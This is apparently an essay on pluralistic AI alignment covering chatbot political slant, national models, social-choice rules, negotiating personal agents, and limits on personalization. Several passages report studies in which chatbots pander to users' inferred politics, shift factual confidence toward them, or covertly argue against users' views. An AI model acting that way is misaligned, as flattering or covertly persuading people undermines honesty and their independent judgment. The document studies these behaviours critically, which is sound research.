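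The "middle" result is less informative than it sounds because the voting guides recorded every party as either for or against each proposal, so a model that wrote balanced texts could not end up close to any party. A score near zero can also result from supporting and opposing texts that cancel out. The similarity between the models is better evidence, though some of it may come from a shared tendency to go along with the prompt. Given neutral prompts, no model wrote mainly opposing texts on any of the 107 proposals. The researchers had not yet finished checking the automatic judgments against human ones.

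A Washington Post investigation, summarized in The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*, found that most of the six models it tested leaned left, including Grok and Gab's chatbot Arya, which their makers present as conservative. The exception this time was Gemini, which gave both sides 93% of the time. The two tests differ on which supplier is unusual and where the others stand, but in both, most suppliers resembled one another. Having several suppliers therefore doesn't guarantee a choice of values, and a group that dislikes one chatbot's defaults may find much the same defaults elsewhere. Companies that all want as many customers as possible have similar reasons to avoid offending people.

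Users can still get other views by asking for them. When the Swedish prompts called a proposal a bad idea, the models wrote against it at least 97% of the time on average. When the prompts called it a good idea, the averages for writing in favor of it ranged from 83% to 93%. So the similarity matters most for people who accept a model's default answer.

Governments can also commission a model. Ukraine is building a national language model called Siaivo. InternetUA's *Від "Дії" до "Мрії"* (2026) reported in August that the developers are adapting Google's Gemma 3 to the Ukrainian language and to the country's history and culture. The state archives have supplied more than 10 terabytes of material, and a committee of over 70 experts assesses the model's language, treatment of culture and history, ethics, legality, and scientific and technical quality. The team plans to finish a test version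 by the end of 2026 and open the model to users in January 2027. In November 2026, India launched the Chariot-1 models, which a domestic company developed under the government's IndiaAI Mission, according to IANS's *Govt launches indigenous Chariot-1 AI foundation models under IndiaAI Mission* (2026).

Siaivo resembles the arrangement in which members share data but choose their own weights. Ukraine benefits from Google's much larger training effort and changes what it wants to change. But Ukrainians still disagree among themselves, and a ministry and its experts decide which views prevail.

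Countries also want national models for reasons other than values. *'Sovereign AI' is really about having a choice* (Gordon, 2026) presents them as a way to avoid depending on one supplier. In June 2026, OpenAI limited the first release of a new model to the United States, and Anthropic shut off all access to some of its models, saying it could not reliably comply with a restriction on foreign nationals (Digital Journal, *OpenAI restricts limited release of new model to US only*, 2026). A group that is happy with how a shared system behaves may still want its own in case someone else switches the shared one off.

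Finally, people could vote on which systems to build. Conitzer and colleagues propose using social choice for this too, but they do not set out a procedure. The 60/40 example shows why the procedure would matter. If there is money for two models and the voters pick the two with the most Borda points, they get A and C. The larger group uses A, the smaller group settles for C, and average utility is 0.88. A and B would have given everyone their favourite and an average of 1. C scores well because it is everybody's second choice, but a second choice adds little once people can choose between two systems.

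A better rule, called the Chamberlin–Courant rule in social choice theory, scores a whole set of systems by how much each voter likes their favorite system in it. Here it picks A and B. It doesn't settle who gets to vote, or whether people outside a group should have a say in a system that only the group will use.

### The costs of having several systems

Conitzer and colleagues warn that building several systems may divide people unnecessarily, since people who disagree about a few questions might be content with one assistant for everything else. A stable division into groups also isn't necessarily good for everyone. Donahue and Kleinberg (2021), in *Optimality and Stability in Federated Learning*, returned to the hospital model and compared stable divisions with the one that minimizes total error, weighting members by how much data they have. Some stable divisions produce more error than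 the best one, but never more than nine times as much. Imposing a simple arrangement can be riskier, because putting everyone together or keeping everyone apart can produce more error than the best division by an arbitrarily large factor.

Some decisions also have to be the same for everybody. Conitzer and colleagues give the example of a US federal government system that affects all citizens. Adopting two such systems would in effect split the country. If a tax office used one system for conservatives and another for progressives, two people with identical incomes could owe different amounts. People who disagree about how such a system should work need a fair way to reach one decision, so methods for improving a single aggregated model matter most here.

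AI systems that serve different groups may have to deal with one another. In 2024, when Conitzer and colleagues warned that AIs with different goals might come into conflict, few people had an AI that acted for them, but many now do. In September 2026, Meta launched Muse, a personal agent that can book travel, make purchases and negotiate for its user (Constantin, 2026, *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent*). More than 10 million people in the US and Canada set up accounts within a month and a half (CNA, 2026, *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy*). OpenAI's rival agents, called Dots, can browse the web, send emails and buy things. OpenAI opened them to its $20-a-month subscribers on 2 December (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*).

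One agent might be selling a used car for someone who would accept $8,000, while another is buying for someone who would pay $10,000. Any price in between leaves both people better off, but every extra dollar for the seller comes from the buyer. If both agents bluff too hard, there is no sale. Even two copies of the same model, with the same values, would have this conflict because they work for different people.

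A single aggregated model therefore cannot prevent such conflicts, but it could make them milder by holding both agents to the same rules, such as a rule against lying about a rival offer. Agents from competing companies have no common rules unless the companies agree on some or a government imposes them. Technical barriers protect people's data and money, but they don't prevent these conflicts. Meta runs each user's agent on a separate virtual machine so that agents cannot reach one another, and a second system pauses Muse for approval before it does anything consequential. Two agents can still negotiate against each other by email.

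Conitzer and colleagues thought it might be best to avoid having AIs with competing goals, or failing that, to design them so that conflict is less likely. The spread of personal agents has made it hard to imagine avoiding competing goals. Research on cooperative AI, which studies how AI systems can reach good outcomes with others whose goals differ, is relevant to designing AIs that are less likely to come into conflict.

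## Filter bubbles, unequal service and limits on personalization

A personal agent has to know a lot about its user, and it can use that knowledge to shape its answers. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, argues that developers should personalize answers in this way, because training on pooled feedback produces a model for an average user who may not exist. Someone whose preferences for directness, formality and level of detail all differ from the majority's gets answers that suit them poorly on all three. Few people match the majority on everything. If 60% of people are in the majority on each of five unrelated traits, only about 8% are in the majority on all five.

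Another argument for personalization is fairness. Most preference data come from English-speaking, Western and educated people, so a shared model's defaults suit them best and other people have to keep correcting it. As evidence that personalization works, Gârbacea cites gains of 15–30% on LaMP, a benchmark for personalized text. But Rezk and colleagues found that models without personalization often did as well, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

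### Does the majority lose anything?

Gârbacea calls personalization a "genuine Pareto improvement", meaning it makes some people better off and nobody worse off. This is plausible for tone and level of detail. A nurse can get a technical explanation of a drug and a patient can get a simple one, and neither loses anything. The 60/40 example, in which the larger group prefers A and the smaller group prefers B, shows what the claim depends on.

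| What happens | Value to the 60% | Value to the 40% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A for everyone | 1 | 0.2 | 0.68 |
| Everyone gets their favourite | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| The system misjudges some people | 0.92 | 0.76 | 0.86 |
| Answer B also harms other people | 0.90 | 1 | 0.94 |

If the system always assigns users to the right group, the smaller group gains and the larger group loses nothing. If it puts 10% of the larger group and 30% of the smaller group in the wrong group, the average is still well above 0.68, but the larger group is worse off than with the shared model. These errors hardly matter for tone, because someone who gets an answer that is too technical can ask for a simpler one.

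Harm to other people is harder to correct. Suppose the question is whether to vaccinate a child against measles, and B is an answer that goes along with a parent's belief that the vaccine causes autism. Large studies have found no such link. Each unvaccinated child makes an outbreak more likely, so the larger group loses something (0.1 in the table) even though its own answers are unchanged. The table also values B at 1 for the parents who want it, although following it could harm their own children.

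Whether the claim holds depends on what counts as a loss. If it counts when people merely dislike what a chatbot tells strangers, almost all personalization causes a loss, because somebody will disapprove of nearly any answer. The claim is easier to defend if only effects like an outbreak count, but it still doesn't cover every answer. Gârbacea accepts this later in the paper by exempting factual accuracy and harm to others from personalization. Gârbacea also warns that people may lose the common knowledge that public debate needs if each gets information from a differently personalized system. That loss would be hard to trace to any single answer.

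### How a chatbot could create a filter bubble

A filter bubble is the narrow range of information a person gets when a system keeps matching what they already like or believe. A personalized news feed can create one by choosing which articles to show. A chatbot writes the answer itself, so it can also change which facts come first, how confident it sounds and what it concludes.

The process can reinforce itself. Suppose a user mentions running a steel workshop, and the chatbot guesses that the user is conservative. When the user asks about tariffs, the chatbot focuses on the factory jobs that tariffs might protect. The user then asks more about those jobs, and the chatbot counts this as evidence for its guess, although its own answer prompted the question. Suppose conservatives raise such questions unprompted twice as often as liberals. A chatbot that started at 50% and counted five of these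 questions as independent evidence would put the probability that the user is conservative at 97%. If its answers had prompted all five, the questions would be almost worthless as evidence of the user's politics.

Chatbots already do the first two parts of this, inferring people's views and adjusting to them. An analysis of 2,050 ChatGPT memories from 80 people, described in the Columbia Journalism Review, found that the system had created 96% of them without being asked. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025), in *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, tested ChatGPT with three personas, two political and one neutral. ChatGPT inferred political views from its memory or from the user's standing instructions, and its answers to other questions reflected those views.

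*AI Pandering* describes a test of ChatGPT and Grok in which language models posed as users and hinted at political views without stating them. In conversations about immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety, the chatbots adjusted how much they agreed with the user and how confidently they stated facts. They moved towards the user's initial view in 60–90% of conversations.

Real users may signal their politics less clearly. The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) reports an audit of real accounts by Princeton University researchers. Between 31 October and 3 November 2026, just before the US midterm elections, they recruited 160 ChatGPT users in Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine, all states with competitive Senate races. A browser extension used each person's account to send ChatGPT questions about the candidates' positions, the current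 administration, whom to vote for and local election news.

The extension asked each question twice with ChatGPT's memory on and twice with it off. ChatGPT never gives exactly the same answer twice, so the researchers used the repeats to separate the effect of memory from ordinary variation. Two AI judges, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1, rated the slant of every answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side) and were not told which answers had used memory.

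Answers with and without memory differed in slant by an average of 0.12 standard deviations more than two answers from the same setting did, or roughly 0.1 points on the judges' scale. Memory moved answers towards the user's party by 0.10 standard deviations on average, and it changed slant most on news questions. When asked for voting advice, ChatGPT made an outright recommendation in only 2 of 576 answers, both with memory on. The researchers found no substantial differences in sources or tone, so the slant seems to come from what the answers emphasized.

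Some answers moved much further. A Democrat asked about Michigan's Senate race and said that protecting democracy mattered most. The judges rated the answer 0 with memory off and −3 with memory on, when it recommended the Democratic candidate. Another user, a Republican, asked about Ohio's race and was most concerned about the price of medicines. Without memory, the judges put that answer at −1.5, and turning memory on brought it to 0. In the Ohio case, memory moved the answer towards the user's side and also made it more balanced, so a shift towards the user does not always create a filter bubble.

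The analysis is preliminary, and the researchers warn that the numbers may change. They measured ChatGPT's answers but did not measure users' opinions. The audit may also miss some personalization, because ChatGPT can often see a user's name and general location even with memory off. Based on the current figures, the average effect is probably too small to notice in a single answer.

### Do slanted answers change opinions?

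In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against each person's view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. Another used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point, while the one open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

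This is reassuring about chatbots that secretly try to change people's minds. A filter bubble would instead work by agreeing with people, and its main effect might be that they keep views they would otherwise have given up. To detect that, researchers would need a comparison group whose chatbot did not favor their views, and enough time for some of that group to change their minds. They would also have to measure the gap between Democrats and Republicans, because a bubble would push the two groups in opposite directions and could widen the gap without changing average opinion.

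Eight weeks is also a short time, and it is unclear how small effects add up. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found that the effect of a conversation with an AI fell from 12.9 percentage points immediately afterwards to 1.9 when the researchers contacted people again in September 2026. If opinions drift back between conversations, small effects could level off at a small total over the years, but if part of each effect lasts, the total could keep growing.

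The little direct evidence on AI that agrees with its users goes against the idea of a filter bubble. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* describes conversations in which an AI had instructions to either strengthen or weaken people's stated views. The conversations made people less confident in their beliefs, with effects lasting up to 21 days, and the researchers found no sign that they strengthened anyone's views. People who have used the same agreeable assistant every day for years might react differently, but none of these experiments lasted long enough to test this.

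### When one model influences everyone

A shared model carries the opposite risk, because any slant it has pushes everybody the same way. *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025) describes an experiment from early 2024 in which talking with several language models made people of all political orientations up to two percentage points more likely to say they would vote for Joe Biden. Nobody had told the models to persuade anyone.

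People who write with a chatbot may also express more similar opinions. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They randomly assigned 45 to write without AI and let the other 55 use GPT-4o mini as they liked. In the second group, 28 people generated less than 40% of their text with the model, and 27 relied on it heavily.

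The share of essays that took no side was 68.9% higher among heavy AI users than among people who wrote without AI. Light users' essays resembled those written without AI. Heavy users found their essays less creative and less in their own voice, but were about as satisfied with them as the people who wrote without AI were with theirs.

The 68.9% figure is a relative increase, not the share of essays that were neutral. The participants also chose how much to use the model, and those with no firm opinion may have relied on it more.

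Abdulhai and colleagues avoided that problem in another test. They took 86 student essays about self-driving cars, written in 2021, before ChatGPT's release, and had models from three companies revise them using the expert feedback the students had received. The students' own revisions had changed the meaning slightly and in various directions. The models changed it more, and in much the same direction, towards support for self-driving cars. Asking the models to correct only the grammar did not prevent this. One student had written that the advantages of self-driving cars did not outweigh the disadvantages. After a model's grammar edit, the essay said that the disadvantages did not outweigh the advantages.

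Gârbacea takes this study as a sign that aggregated training suppresses diversity of opinion. The study's design does not support that claim, because the researchers did not compare aggregated models with personalized ones. The grammar edits also suggest a simpler remedy than personalization, since a model can preserve a student's conclusion just by following the draft, without a profile of the student.

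### Unequal service

Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2024), in *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment*, expect personalization to help some people whom standard models serve badly, such as people with disabilities and speakers of neglected dialects. But these people may also have to do the most work, because they have to keep correcting a system whose defaults give other users good answers from the first message. Kirk and colleagues compare this work to unpaid labour that benefits the company.

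Personalization depends on feedback from each user, so people who give the system little information get a worse fit. These would include new users, occasional users and people who switch memory off for privacy. Gârbacea regards the lack of data on new users as an engineering problem that developers can solve.

The available solutions also have drawbacks. Asking people about their preferences takes effort from them. Learning from their conversations takes time and personal data. In the analysis described by the Columbia Journalism Review, 28% of the ChatGPT memories contained information that EU privacy law classes as sensitive. A developer could instead assume that a new user resembles other people of the same age, country or religion. Kirk and colleagues object that this puts people into categories without their consent and oversimplifies who they are. The people this assumption would misjudge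 are also among those who could gain the most from personalization.

If personalized systems bring benefits in education or health, people who cannot afford them will fall further behind. Kirk and colleagues also raise the reverse possibility, that poorer people will have to rely on AI as a cheap and inferior substitute for human services.

### Who should set the limits?

Gârbacea, like Kirk and colleagues, wants to let systems adapt to users within limits, which Gârbacea calls bounded personalization. The case of the parent who believes the measles vaccine causes autism is a useful test of where those limits should lie, because it involves a factual mistake, a parent's right to decide and a risk to other children.

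Kirk and colleagues propose three tiers, in which a lower tier cannot override a higher one. The top tier is the law, which rules out material such as incitement to genocide for every user. Within the law, each company sets its own limits, so one might allow a model to have far-right or far-left values while another allows only centrist values. Users decide the rest, such as reading level and style.

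This makes clear who decides, but gives less guidance on what they should decide. Where no law stops a chatbot from playing down the benefits of a vaccine, the company decides what its chatbot tells the parent. One company could insist on the medical evidence while a rival sold a chatbot for vaccine sceptics. Companies also have a commercial reason to tell customers what they want to hear.

Gârbacea gives more guidance on content, using three categories:

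- **Adapt freely:** style, tone, length, format and level of expertise.
- **Adapt with safeguards:** value-laden or sensitive topics, and answers to vulnerable people. The safeguards include transparency and giving users control over what the system has learned about them.
- **Keep universal:** factual accuracy, safety-critical information and anything that could harm other people.

The vaccine's safety belongs in the last category, so the parent should get the same evidence as everyone else. The chatbot could still adapt its explanation by starting with the parent's worry about autism and using plain language.

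Emphasis is the difficult case, though Gârbacea groups it with style and tone as something that mainly affects the user. An answer that opens with a vaccine's rare side effects and mentions the dangers of measles only in its last line can mislead even if every statement in it is accurate. The slant in the Algorithms+Elections Project audit also seems to have come from emphasis. Emphasis therefore needs safeguards, at least on topics like these. Gârbacea calls for setting the limits on personalization through open deliberation and a process that people can challenge, but does not name a body to run it.

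Stray offers a rule for contested topics that does cover emphasis. Among answers with equal approval rates on every side, the chatbot should give the one that the most people would say fairly includes their view. Surveys would measure approval. If 80% of one side and 50% of the other approve of one answer, and 60% of each side approve of another, the rule selects the second, despite its lower average. People can approve of an answer as fair without agreeing with all of it.

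Stray rejects the simpler rule that AI should never persuade anyone. Good arguments sometimes change people's minds, so a model trained to leave opinions unchanged might hide those arguments or even lie.

Equal approval works badly for the factual part of the parent's question. If many vaccine sceptics approve only of answers that treat a link between vaccines and autism as an open question, the rule pushes the chatbot towards giving such answers. Stray presents the rule as a default for when more specific knowledge is lacking, which would allow medical evidence to take priority. The rule suits questions such as whether schools should require vaccination, because people who agree on the evidence can still disagree about the policy.

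Under this rule, members of the public judge the answers, but someone still has to decide which topics are contested and which groups count as sides. For the parent, that decision matters more than the survey, because the sceptics' approval helps determine the answer only if the developer treats vaccine safety as a contested topic rather than a matter of fact.
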